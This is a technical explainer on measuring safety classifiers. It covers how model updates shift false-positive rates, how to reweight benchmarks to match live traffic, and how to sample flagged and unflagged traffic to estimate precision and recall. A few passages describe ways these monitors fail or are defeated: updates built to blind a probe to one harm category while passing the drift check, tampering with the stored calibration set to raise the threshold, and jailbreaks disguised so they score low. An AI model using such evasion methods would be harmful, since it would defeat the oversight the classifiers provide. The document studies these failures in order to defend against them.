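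A shift in scores can multiply the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. An update that raises every score by half a standard deviation increases the false-positive rate to 3.4% without changing AUROC. For a classifier that flags 0.05% of harmless items, the same shift multiplies the rate by about five. Shire and Kim's Mistral example fits this pattern, with a smaller relative increase when the original threshold flagged 5% of harmless prompts.

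Their label-free check builds on the same calculation. The operator keeps the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold and runs them through the updated model. From the mean and standard deviation of their scores before and after, the check computes the share of a bell curve that lies above the threshold T:

estimated change = [1 − Φ((T − new mean) / new SD)] / [1 − Φ((T − old mean) / old SD)]

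Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so each bracket is an estimated false-positive rate. The check raises an alarm if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Shire and Kim tested it on 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer from the first group. It caught 92% of the cases where the real rate had doubled or halved, and correctly passed 90% of the others. A rule based on falls in AUROC caught 2%. Counting how many stored prompts now exceeded the threshold worked about as well as using the normal distribution, catching 94% and passing 89%.

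"Label-free" here means the operator needs no new labels. The stored prompts must already be known to be harmless, and they must still resemble live traffic, because the check can't detect changes in what users send. The check also doesn't measure recall. Shire and Kim built malicious updates that prevented the probe from detecting one category of harm, and in three of five attempts neither the check nor the AUROC rule detected the problem.

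Resetting the threshold using the stored prompts returned the false-positive rate to within 2% of its target in all nine cases of the first group. On the Mistral update, recall fell from 40% before the update to 35% after the reset. The stored set also needs protection from tampering. When the researchers put ten high-scoring harmful prompts into a set of 1,000, the reset threshold rose so high that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

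In an earlier simulation, *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) applied artificial drift to the embeddings that a frozen toxicity classifier takes as input, and AUROC fell by about 40%. Shire and Kim's real updates barely changed AUROC, so artificial drift of that size probably overstates the damage to ranking. However, a test that measures only ranking makes the threshold seem more reliable than it is.

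### Changes in prevalence and in meaning

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately created the other two shifts and measured how much they hurt performance. The test used CLINC, a dataset for classifying requests to a virtual assistant by what the user wants. CLINC contains no safety violations, so the results illustrate the mechanisms but shouldn't be used as forecasts for a safety classifier. The system acts on a prediction only when its confidence is high enough. Precision here is the share of those predictions that are correct, and the target was 90%.

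To test a change in prevalence, the team raised the share of requests that fit none of the known intents from 6.25% in the original pool to 30%. With the old thresholds, precision fell to 0.753. Reweighting the calibration data with the true proportions restored precision to 0.935, but the system then acted on only 46% of requests. With estimated proportions, the system acted on 69% of requests and precision was 0.867, below the target.

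To test the change in meaning, the team kept the requests the same and turned a fraction of the confident correct predictions into errors. Reweighting could not help because the inputs had not changed. When the fraction was 5%, fresh labels restored precision to 0.913, with the system acting on about half of requests. At 10%, the system could no longer meet the target on any requests.

Small changes in meaning were also hard to detect. A monitor that labeled 5% of traffic detected a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 probes (checks on live traffic), probably because it had too few labels. Five percent of 2,000 requests is 100, and a 2.5% change would alter two or three of them. The problem is harder for safety classifiers because even smaller changes can matter. In the running example, the widened policy altered only 1,500 of 10 million labels, or 0.015%, yet cut recall from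 80% to 52%.

Safety policies change over time and differ between benchmarks. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that Meta's Llama Guard family went from 6 harm categories to 13. *CourtGuard* (2026) examined ToxicChat items whose labels flipped under a different policy. Some were jailbreak attempts that the chatbot had refused, which are violations if the policy covers what the user tried to do but harmless if it covers only what the model produced. A classifier that reads whole exchanges and follows the output-only policy perfectly could still appear to miss many violations on ToxicChat.

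Developers sometimes adjust benchmark results for disputed labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports results on its English benchmark with the original labels and again after removing items its developers consider mislabeled, including apparent misses that are safe under the guard's own policy. The adjusted figure is more relevant to an operator with that policy, but it favours the guard unless the developers examine the items the guard got right as carefully as the ones it got wrong.

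Giving the classifier the new policy in its instructions may not be enough to change its verdicts. *SingGuard* (2026) attributes this to training on fixed labels, which teaches a guard to associate surface features with a verdict, and trains its own guard on the same content under different policies. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested image guards on the same picture under different policies and found that they often kept their original verdict. An operator should therefore expect a classifier to repeat many of its earlier decisions after a policy change. Sandoval and Topcu also assume this when they predict where a classifier will depart from the operator's policy.

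### Reweighting a benchmark to match live traffic

If only the mix of inputs has changed, the operator can repair a benchmark estimate without labeling any live traffic. Importance weighting counts each benchmark item more or less heavily according to how common its kind is in live traffic:

weight(x) = p_live(x) / p_benchmark(x)

The estimated false-positive rate is the total weight of the flagged harmless items divided by the total weight of all harmless items. Estimated recall is the same ratio for violations. The method is valid if p(y | x) is the same in the benchmark and live traffic, because multiplying p_benchmark(x) × p(y | x) by the weight then gives the live distribution, p_live(x) × p(y | x).

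The weights can be simple. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phone apps, weights each app by its share of unlabeled live traffic divided by its share of the calibration data, up to a cap. In the biology example, biology questions make up 1% of the benchmark and 3% of live traffic, so they get a weight of 3 and everything else gets a weight of 0.98. The operator only has to count biology questions to compute these weights, and the weighted rate is 0.11%, which is correct.

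When prevalence changes, benchmark items are weighted by class instead. The weight for violations is their share of live traffic divided by their share of the benchmark, and the weight for harmless items is calculated the same way. These weights don't change recall or the false-positive rate, and the precision formula already includes the same correction.

Weighting fails when the benchmark has too few items of a type that is common in live traffic. Suppose biology questions are 10% of live traffic but only 10 of 10,000 harmless benchmark items, so each gets a weight of 100. If the classifier flags 3% of such questions, there is about a 74% chance that it flags none of the ten, and the weighted estimate then misses the main source of false alarms. If it flags one, the estimated false alarm rate for biology questions is more than three times too high. If the benchmark has no biology questions,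 weighting cannot account for them. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the usual compromise, raising the weights to a power below 1, which makes the estimate steadier but corrects less of the shift.

When items don't fall into obvious categories, the operator has to estimate the weights from the items themselves. A common method trains a second model to distinguish benchmark items from live ones and converts its odds into weights. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) applied this method to the internal representations of four safety classifiers. For three of them, the second model separated the two sets perfectly, so every benchmark item got the minimum weight. These equal weights left the benchmark error rate uncorrected, and the procedure gave no sign of failure. Effective sample size, a standard diagnostic,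 is highest when all weights are equal, so an operator should also count how many weights have hit the limit.

Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions helped. On jailbreaks from public collections, the share of items whose true label fell within the adjusted prediction set rose by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma. This is weak evidence that importance weighting works, because Leong's calibration items were all harmless and the shifted items were all harmful. The labels therefore changed along with the inputs, and importance weighting can't correct for both.

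The more a classifier's error rates vary between inputs, the more accurate the weights need to be. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) derives an error bound whose leading term multiplies the error in the weights by how much the classifier's risk varies between inputs. If the false-positive rate were the same on every topic, wrong weights would not affect the estimate. It therefore makes sense to define categories by where the classifier's error rates differ most, even if other categories describe the traffic better.

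The same bound has a separate term for changes in meaning, which the paper calls "not estimable without test labels". Importance weights depend only on the inputs, so if the input distribution hasn't changed, every weight is 1 and the estimate stays the same. Two services could receive identical traffic and log identical scores while their correct labels differed, and no calculation on the unlabeled logs could tell them apart. Alarms that monitor the distribution of scores have the same limitation. Leong's alarm also had a false-alarm rate 5.4 times higher on mixed traffic until it was recalibrated on representative data.

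When the change in meaning comes from the operator's own policy, the operator knows when it happened. Reviewers can relabel the stored benchmark under the new policy, and weighting by the live mix then works as before. The operator gets no such notice of a new slang term or an unfamiliar method of causing harm, and can learn its effect on the error rates only by labeling some current traffic.

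## Measuring precision by reviewing a sample of flagged items

Reading flagged exchanges is a much better use of reviewers' time than reading random traffic. In the running example, a sample of 300 flagged exchanges would contain about 42 violations, while 300 exchanges drawn from all traffic would almost certainly contain none. The operator can estimate precision as the share of reviewed flags that are violations, then use it to calculate the false-positive rate. To measure misses, the operator needs a separate sample of unflagged traffic.

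### Drawing and labeling the sample

The operator first freezes the classifier and its threshold, because an estimate that mixes two versions doesn't give the precision of either one. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in the last quarter of 2025. A sample drawn from that whole quarter would mix the faulty period with the normal ones. The review rules need to stay fixed too. In the same quarter, Meta's estimate of the prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping versioned records that link each verdict to the monitor's configuration at the time.

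The next step in shadow mode is to log every flag and, where the operator's privacy terms allow, save the content at the same time, since it may later be deleted. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) audited the social network's default moderation from its public log. The service applied about 15.7 million labels to posts in 2025, but the audit could retrieve the posts for only 10.7 million of them, partly because some records had been deleted. If the missing posts were more often violations than the surviving ones, the audit understates precision.

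The operator then draws the sample at random, so that every flag in the log has the same chance of selection. The first 300 flags on a Monday morning are not a random sample, and neither are the flags an engineer found interesting.

Reviewers label each item against the written policy without seeing its score. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which tests a classifier of AI security incidents on 1,200 human-labeled cases, has reviewers record a judgment before they see the classifier's output, so that they don't anchor on it. If the batch contains only flagged items, reviewers still know the classifier's decision on each one even with the score hidden, and mixing in some unflagged items fixes this.

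Reviewers also need enough context to apply the policy. In the Bluesky audit, two authors judged 1,000 labeled posts safe or unsafe, and a third broke ties. They read each post without the thread it belonged to. They agreed with the service on 90.9% of posts that started a thread but only 71.5% of replies, and they often noted that they needed more context. Some of that gap probably reflects the review conditions rather than Bluesky's mistakes.

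Reviewers won't be able to decide every item. Suppose they find 42 violations among 300 flagged items and can't decide another 15. Precision in the sample is then between 14% and 19%, depending on how many of the 15 are violations. Dropping the undecided items gives 14.7% and hides that range. It is better to report them separately. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems that look for errors in scientific papers, reports ambiguous flags separately from clearly false ones.

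### The interval around the estimate

Now suppose the reviewers settle every item, make no mistakes, and find 42 violations in 300 flags. Estimated precision is 42/300, or 14%. Another random 300 would have given a slightly different number, so the estimate needs an interval. A good default is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of violations, n is the number of flags reviewed, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.14 and n = 300, the interval runs from about 10.5% to 18.4%. More reviews narrow it, as the following figures show for samples with the same 14% share:

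| Flags reviewed | Violations found | 95% interval for precision | Reading time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 42 | 10.5% to 18.4% | 2.5 hours |
| 1,000 | 140 | 12.0% to 16.3% | about 8 hours |
| 3,000 | 420 | 12.8% to 15.3% | 25 hours |

The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of reviews, so ten times as many reviews make it about a third as wide. The amount of traffic hardly matters unless the sample covers much of the log. A service with a hundred times as many flags would need the same 300 reviews to get the same interval. But if all 3,000 reviews came from a single day's 5,800 flags, the interval for that day's precision would be about 30% narrower than the one in the table.

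The simpler textbook interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same answer at 14% but is unreliable near 0% and 100%. Singh and colleagues reviewed 111 posts that Bluesky had labeled as porn and judged all of them unsafe. The textbook interval for that result has zero width, which wrongly implies that the label's precision is certain to be 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 96.7% to 100%.

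A sample of about 110 items gives a wide confidence interval when precision is near 50%. For Bluesky's "rude" label, reviewers agreed with the label on 50.9% of 112 posts, and the Wilson interval runs from about 42% to 60%.

### Dividing flags by score

A simple random sample of flagged items gives precision at the current threshold. An operator deciding where to set the threshold can measure precision at several thresholds with the same number of reviews by dividing the flagged items into score bands and sampling each band separately.

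Suppose the classifier in the running example scores exchanges from 0 to 1 and flags everything above 0.5. The operator splits the day's 5,800 flags into three bands and reviews 100 from each:

| Score | Flags in the log | Reviewed | Violations found | Estimated violations in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 3,500 | 100 | 3 | 105 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 1,700 | 100 | 12 | 204 |
| Above 0.9 | 600 | 100 | 82 | 492 |
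| Total | 5,800 | 300 | 97 | 801 |

The last column estimates the violations in each band by multiplying the number of flags by the share of reviewed flags that were violations. Precision at any band edge is the estimated violations above it divided by the flags above it. This gives 14% (801/5,800) at the current threshold, 30% (696/2,300) at 0.7, and 82% at 0.9. A simple random sample of 300 would have included only about 31 flags from the top band, too few to estimate precision at 0.9 with much accuracy.

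The weighting is needed because the sample over-represents high scores. Reviewers found 97 violations in 300 items, but the unweighted rate of 32% is more than double the classifier's true precision.

The confidence interval needs weighting as well. If W is a band's share of all flags, n is the number of flags reviewed in it, and p is the fraction of those that are violations, the standard error of overall precision is the square root of the sum over bands of W² × p(1 − p)/n. In the example, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 17%. This is somewhat narrower than the interval from 300 reviews sampled without bands, because flags within a band are more alike than flags in general.

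In this example, precision just above the threshold is 3%, far below the 14% average over all flags. A gap like this is typical of any classifier whose scores help distinguish violations from harmless items. The odds rule for flags also works for a single score, using the ratio of how common that score is among violations to how common it is among harmless items. That ratio tends to rise with the score, so precision does too. The average includes the high-scoring flags, so it exceeds the precision just above the threshold.

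The lowest band matters most when the operator considers a small change to the threshold, because only items that score near the threshold would be affected. Raising it to 0.7 would remove about 3,400 of the day's 5,000 false flags and lose an estimated 105 of the 801 true ones. This looks like a good trade if the estimate of 105 is accurate, but it is based on only three violations in 100 reviews. The interval for that band is 1.0% to 8.5%, so the real loss could be anywhere from about 36 to nearly 300. It would be worth reviewing more items in the lowest band before relying on the estimate. These reviews can't be used to estimate the effect of lowering the threshold, because none of them cover items that scored below 0.5.

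Items with high scores can also be false positives. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) inspected the tweets that scored in the top 0.5% for hatefulness in each language and country. On average, 38% of them were offensive but not hateful, so average precision was at most 62%. Raising the threshold further might not help much if the classifier confuses profanity with hate.

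The same arithmetic applies to groups other than score bands, such as harm categories. Singh and colleagues drew about 111 posts for each of nine labels and reported an overall precision of 83.7%, an average that weights every label equally. However, porn accounts for about 71% of the posts carrying those labels, and "rude" for 2%. Weighting each label's precision by its number of posts gives about 95%, which is a better estimate of the chance that a randomly chosen labeled post is unsafe. This estimate depends heavily on the 111 porn posts. If that label's precision were at the bottom of its interval instead of 100%, the weighted figure would fall to about 93%.

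### Many flags from one source

The Wilson interval assumes that the reviewed flags are independent. Flags from one user or one automated script are often all correct or all incorrect, so they provide less information than the same number of flags from separate users.

Fortune (2025) published an Associated Press analysis of alerts in Lawrence, Kansas, from Gaggle, software that monitors students' accounts. School officials called students in one photography class to the principal's office over suspected nudity, but it was a false alarm. Similar photographs from a single class can cause many false flags, and the next term may have no such class.

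A simple random sample of flagged items gives a valid interval for precision on the log it came from, even if the flags cluster by user or script. That interval is too narrow for predicting next month's precision, because the users and scripts will be different. The same formula also gives too narrow an interval if the operator saves effort by picking some users at random and reviewing all their flags.

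The design effect measures the loss of information:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of reviewed flags per source. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the labels from one source are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than the labels of any two flags, and 1 if they are always identical. The effective sample size is the number of reviews divided by the design effect.

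Suppose the 300 reviewed flags come from 60 users with five flags each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5, or 3, so the 300 reviews are equivalent to about 100 independent ones. If 14% of the reviewed flags are violations, the 95% interval widens from 10.5–18.4% to about 8.5–22.1%.

The plain average of flags per source is misleading when some sources produce far more flags than others. Suppose one script produced 1,000 of the day's flags and supplies about 52 of the 300 reviewed, while each of the other 248 comes from a different user. The average is only 1.2 reviewed flags per source. The formula's m should instead be the sum of the squared counts divided by the total, which is (52² + 248)/300, or 9.8. If ρ is 1, the sample gives only about as much information as 30 independent flags. A sensible operator would count the script's flags exactly, review a few of them, and estimate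 precision separately for the other users' flags.

Resampling avoids the need to estimate ρ. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* computes its intervals with a bootstrap over papers. It repeatedly draws whole papers at random with replacement, recalculates the share of false flags each time, and takes the range that covers 95% of the results. Each system's flags came from only 15 error-free papers per field, and one system raised 131 flags on one set of 15. Fifteen clusters is few for this method, so the intervals are rough. An operator can resample users in the same way.

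### The false-positive rate from the same sample

The sample also gives an estimate of how many harmless exchanges the classifier flags:

false-positive rate = flags × (1 − precision) / harmless traffic

In the running example, 5,800 × 0.86 is about 4,990 false flags. Nearly all of the 10 million exchanges are harmless, so dividing by the total gives a false positive rate of 0.05%.

The estimate of the false-positive rate is much tighter than the estimate of precision. As precision rises across its interval from 10.5% to 18.4%, the false-positive rate falls only from 0.052% to 0.047%, because most flags are false throughout that range. When nearly all flags are correct, precision has the tighter estimate. If reviewers find three false flags in 300, the interval for precision is 97.1% to 99.7%, but the upper bound on the number of false flags is eight or nine times the lower bound.

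Some papers use "false-positive rate" for a different quantity. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* defines it as the share of flags that are false, which is one minus precision. A more structured prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false flags on machine-learning papers from 12 to 9, but it also cut total flags from 131 to 69. By this definition, the rate rose from 9% to 13%. If false flags were instead divided by the amount of harmless material, which was the same both times, the rate would have fallen by a quarter.

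The 0.4% that Anthropic reports for its coding agent is a false-positive rate in the usual sense. It corresponds to about 40 wrongful blocks in the sample of 10,000. If the calls are independent, the interval around the rate is roughly 0.3% to 0.5%. Calls from the same session probably aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Why published figures are hard to compare

Precision depends on prevalence, so the same classifier can have very different precision on two products. With the error rates Anthropic measured for its coding agent, about 17% of blocks would be correct on a product where one tool call in 1,000 is dangerous, and about 68% on a product where one in 100 is. An operator who saw only those precision figures might wrongly conclude that the second product had the better classifier.

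Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, tie any precision figure to a narrowly defined set of decisions and warn that results don't carry over from one such set to another. Among other conditions, a single version of the model must have made all the decisions under the same policy, in one market and language, and over a fixed period. Few published figures would meet these conditions.

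Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. These are averages over many policies and languages. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes essentially the same method as the one above. Reviewers label samples of content the company has acted on, sometimes with two people labeling each item and a third settling disagreements, and Meta calculates a 95% range. *Precision* doesn't give the sample size, so outsiders can't check how wide the range should be.

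Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company removed less than 1% of all content and that less than 0.1% of all content was removed incorrectly. The second figure is the removal rate multiplied by one minus precision, and it is easier than precision to interpret as a burden on users. It is close to a false-positive rate, because nearly all content is harmless.

The Gaggle alerts had much lower precision. School officials dismissed almost two-thirds of more than 1,200 alerts as nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework. Precision was therefore a little over a third, with no sampling error for that period if officials assessed every alert. But officials called an alert a nonissue when they thought it needed no action, and Gaggle may have applied its own rules correctly in some of those cases.

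According to the European Commission, EU law requires online platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the law doesn't define "accuracy". Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions as accurate. This figure seems to be precision, but it is comparable with Meta's 91% only if the two companies sampled and confirmed their decisions in the same way.

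Comparing two groups of flags can mislead even when the figures come from a single company. Anthropic used a model to re-grade coding sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, where a classifier approves the actions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions. But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the rate of harm across all sessions also depends on how often the pipeline flagged each kind. If it flagged auto-mode sessions three times as often as manual-approval sessions, auto mode would have slightly more flagged harm per session, by a ratio of 7.2 to 6.3.

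## Measuring misses in traffic that was not flagged

Reviewing flags can't reveal misses, because a miss is a violation that the classifier didn't flag. In the running example, the 9,994,200 unflagged exchanges include 200 misses, or about one in 50,000. Reviewers would have to read about 150,000 randomly chosen unflagged exchanges to find three misses on average. At thirty seconds each, that would take 1,250 hours, whereas 2.5 hours of reading flags gave a usable estimate of precision.

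Recall depends on the number of true flags and the number of misses. A review of flagged items gives the number of true flags, about 800 in the example, so nearly all the uncertainty about recall comes from the number of misses.

### Random review and the rule of three

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show how the number of labels needed to measure recall grows as violations become rarer. For a random sample of all traffic:

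reviews needed = recall × (1 − recall) / (standard error² × prevalence)

Measuring a recall of 80% with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 640,000 reviews when prevalence is 0.01%. Only the violations in that sample, about 64 of them, contribute to the estimate. Measuring an accuracy of 80% equally well would take just 64 reviews, because the formula for its standard error has no prevalence term. Knowing the exact number of true flags would only reduce the 640,000 reviews to about 510,000.

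Few operators can review that much, and a smaller random sample of unflagged traffic will usually contain no misses. By the rule of three, if n randomly chosen items contain no violations, the share of violations in unflagged traffic is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the true share is r, the chance of finding none in n items is (1 − r)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so any share above 3/n would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time.

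The following limits apply to the running example, taking the 800 true flags as exact:

| Unflagged exchanges reviewed, with no misses found | Upper bound on misses a day | Lower bound on recall | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 100,000 | 0.8% | 2.5 hours |
| 3,000 | about 10,000 | 7% | 25 hours |
| 30,000 | about 1,000 | 44% | 250 hours |
| 150,000 | about 200 | 80% | 1,250 hours |

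Finding no violations in a sample of 3,000 unflagged items supports the claim that at least 99.9% of unflagged traffic is harmless, but the classifier could still miss 93% of violations. The share of unflagged items that are violations, sometimes called the false omission rate, is easy to confuse with the false-negative rate. In the running example, the false omission rate is 0.002% (200 in 9,994,200) and the false-negative rate is 20% (200 in 1,000).

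Even 150,000 reviews give only a rough estimate. If reviewers find the expected three misses, the 95% interval is about 40 to 580 misses a day, or a recall between 58% and 95%. This also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, but a reviewer who wrongly marks one harmless exchange in 1,000 as a violation would report about 50 times as many misses as there are.

An operator can spread the review over a month, reading 5,000 unflagged exchanges a day to reach 150,000. The resulting estimate is an average for the month, so a new jailbreak that spread in the last week would hardly affect it.

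### Sampling the likeliest misses more heavily

Reviewers who sample unflagged traffic at random spend most of their effort on exchanges that are almost certainly harmless. The classifier's score can help them focus the search, because many misses score just below the threshold. Suppose the 50,000 highest-scoring unflagged exchanges in the running example contain 160 of the 200 misses, or about one miss per 310 exchanges. The other 9,944,200 exchanges contain the remaining 40, or about one per 250,000.

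The operator reviews 5,000 exchanges from the top band and finds 16 misses, then reviews 2,000 from the rest and finds none. To combine the two samples, the operator counts each miss in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

estimated misses = sum, over all misses found, of 1 / (chance of selecting that item)

Every exchange in the top band had a 10% chance of selection, so each of the 16 misses found there counts as ten, giving an estimated 160 misses. The rest of the unflagged traffic adds none to the estimate. Estimated recall is therefore 800/(800 + 160), or 83%, close to the true 80%.

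However, the rule of three still applies to the low-scoring traffic. Finding no misses in a sample of 2,000 is compatible with a miss rate of 0.15%, which would mean about 15,000 misses in 9.9 million exchanges. Recall could then be as low as 800/(800 + 160 + 15,000), or about 5%. An operator who reported only the 83% would be assuming that the low-scoring traffic contains no misses, after checking about one in 5,000 of those exchanges.

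The inverse-probability estimator is unbiased for the number of misses, but a single estimate can be far off. A sample of 2,000 from the rest has less than a 1% chance of including any of the 40 misses. If it did include one, that miss would count as nearly 5,000, and estimated recall would drop to about 13%. The estimate for the rest averages 40 over many repetitions, but any one repetition gives either zero or several thousand.

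Lowering the bound for the rest to 200 misses would take about 150,000 clean reviews, no fewer than without bands. But the bands make a clean result much more likely. A random sample of 150,000 has a 55% chance of containing no misses if it is drawn from the rest, compared with 5% if it is drawn from all unflagged traffic.

When a classifier has two stages, reviewers can look for misses among the items that the first stage escalated and the second stage cleared. In Anthropic's classifier for its coding agent, the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%, and about 60% of the misses were actions that the first stage had caught and the second had cleared. Only about 8% of harmless tool calls were escalated and then cleared. Reviewing these items would be an efficient way to find misses, but it would provide no information about the actions that passed the first stage.

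### How to divide the reviews

Survey statisticians have a standard answer to how many reviews each band should get. The variance of the estimated total is smallest when the number of reviews in a band is proportional to:

items in the band × √(miss rate × (1 − miss rate))

In the example, this puts about 12% of the reviews in the top band and 88% in the rest. The rest gets most of the reviews because it holds 99.5% of the exchanges, even though it holds only a fifth of the misses. An exchange in the top band is still about 28 times as likely to be selected, which is the square root of the roughly 800-fold difference in miss rate. Reviewers will be tempted to spend nearly all their time in the top band because they find more misses there. They would then get a precise estimate of the 160 misses in that band and learn almost nothing about the others.

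With the best allocation, the variance is about a quarter of what a random sample of the same size would give, so 39,000 reviews give the same variance as 150,000 random ones. This comparison overstates the benefit of banding if the operator needs a lower bound on recall. About 34,000 of the 39,000 reviews would come from the rest of the traffic, and there is an 87% chance that they would contain no misses. The operator would then have to use the rule of three, which gives an upper bound of almost 900 misses in that part of the traffic.

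Several papers have developed this idea for classifiers. Bennett and Carvalho (2010), in *Online Stratified Sampling*, divided items into bands and adjusted the allocation as labels arrived. Their method reduced labeling by about 20% on average, but they used it to estimate precision, where violations are far less scarce. Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2010), in *Active Estimation of F-Measures*, derived the sampling distribution with the lowest variance for F-measures, which generalise F1 by letting precision and recall carry different weights. Putting all the weight on recall gives a simple rule:

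- for an unflagged item, chance of selection ∝ recall × √(probability that it is a violation)
- for a flagged item, chance of selection ∝ (1 − recall) × √(probability that it is a violation)

If recall is 80%, an unflagged item should be four times as likely to be selected for review as a flagged item with the same probability of being a violation. Under this rule, about 2% of reviews in the running example go to flagged exchanges, 12% to the top unflagged band and 86% to the remaining unflagged exchanges. If the goal were to estimate only precision, every review would go to flagged items under the same theory.

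The rule requires the recall and the violation probabilities, which the operator is trying to estimate. *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2017) presents an algorithm, OASIS, that estimates them as it samples. OASIS sorts items into bands by score and uses the average score in each band as its initial estimate of the share of positives there. It then picks a band by applying the rule with its current estimates, draws a random item from that band, gets a label, updates the band's estimate and repeats.

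If this procedure sampled only according to its current estimates, a band with an estimated rate of zero would get no reviews, and the estimate could never be corrected. OASIS therefore draws a small fraction of its samples at random from the whole pool, 0.1% in the experiments. That is enough to prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the number of labels grows without limit. But 0.1% of a budget of 10,000 reviews is ten, and ten clean reviews put no useful limit on the misses in 9.9 million exchanges. An operator who wants a useful limit has to reserve a much larger share of reviews for low-scoring traffic.

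OASIS was built for finding duplicate records in databases, where non-matching pairs can outnumber matching ones by more than 3,000 to 1. It cut labeling by up to 83% without losing accuracy. Dividing items into bands but sampling each band in proportion to its size did little better than random sampling, so the benefit came from oversampling. On a collection of tweets with balanced classes, all the methods did about equally well.

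The 2020 paper extended the approach to other measures, including the curve of precision against recall as the threshold changes. In one test, the pool held about 54,000 pairs of product records, 50 of which matched. With 5,000 labels, the curves from random samples varied so much that they were useless for choosing a threshold, while the curves from adaptive sampling stayed close to the true one.

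These results are encouraging, but the tests were easier than the operator's problem. In the most unbalanced pools, roughly one in 1,000 to one in 3,400 pairs was a match, compared with one miss in 50,000 unflagged exchanges in the running example. The product pool was also small enough that 5,000 labels covered 9% of it. To cover the same share of a day's unflagged traffic, the operator would have to read more than 900,000 exchanges.

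### Misses with low scores

Sampling by score works best when misses score higher than harmless traffic. But a jailbreak that successfully disguises a dangerous request as a cooking question may get a very low score. Sampling by score then makes reviewers less likely to see the classifier's worst mistakes.

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem with image classifiers in *Active Testing*. Their method selects test items in proportion to the model's predicted error on each one, then reweights the results to remove the resulting bias. The simplest way to predict the errors is from the model's own uncertainty. For a standard neural network trained on only 250 images, this gave worse estimates than random selection. On a harder dataset with a full-sized training set, the model's uncertainty understated some of its errors by orders of magnitude because the model was confident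 about wrong answers.

Using a separate model to predict the errors worked better. In the test with 250 training images, the best choice was a random forest, which needs little compute and is quite different from the network being tested. It helped by disagreeing with the network where the network was wrong. In the larger tests, the predictions came from several separately trained networks. Active testing then needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection on the simpler datasets and half as many on the hardest. Those savings are for estimating average error on datasets without rare classes, so they may not hold for estimating recall. The finding about confident mistakes probably does apply to recall, since a confident mistake on a violation is a miss with a low score.

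An operator can follow the same advice by ranking unflagged traffic with something other than the classifier under test, such as another company's guard model, a model judge or the account's history. Suppose a second detector places 30 of the 40 low-scoring misses in the running example among its own top 100,000 exchanges. Reviewing 10,000 of those at random would turn up about three misses, whereas reviewing 10,000 random exchanges from all the low-scoring traffic would probably turn up none. The other 9.8 million exchanges would still contain ten misses, and the rule of three would give no tighter a bound on them than before.

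The second detector is most useful if it fails on different violations from the first. Two guards trained on similar data may both give a low score to the same disguised request, and reviewers following either ranking would never see it. (The overlap between two detectors' catches can also be used to estimate the total number of violations, which depends on a similar assumption.)

### Prevalence measurement by platforms

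Social media companies have measured violations in ordinary traffic for years. Google's *Transparency Report* defines YouTube's violative view rate as the share of video views in a quarter that went to videos breaking YouTube's rules, excluding spam. To estimate this rate, YouTube samples views and sends the videos to reviewers. When YouTube (2021) first published the measure, the latest rate was 0.16% to 0.18%, down more than 70% from the same quarter of 2017.

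Weighting by views makes sense for a video platform, where one violating video may have a million viewers and another none. An exchange with a chatbot usually has one reader, so for an AI service the share of views and the share of exchanges are about the same.

At these rates, random sampling is practical. A sample of 10,000 views contains about 17 violating ones, while a sample of 10,000 unflagged exchanges from the running example would have only about a one-in-five chance of containing any misses. But a 95% interval as narrow as 0.16% to 0.18% would require a simple random sample of about 650,000 views.

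A platform's published prevalence alone doesn't show its recall. YouTube removes violations when it finds them, so its rate covers only views of violating videos that it had not yet removed. A rate of 0.17% would mean that removals prevented about 90% of the views of violating videos if those videos would otherwise have drawn 1.7% of all views, but only about 10% if they would have drawn 0.19%.

YouTube also reported in its announcement that automated systems detected 94% of violating content. This figure can only be a share of the violations that YouTube eventually found. Recall would also include in its denominator the violating videos that nobody ever identified.

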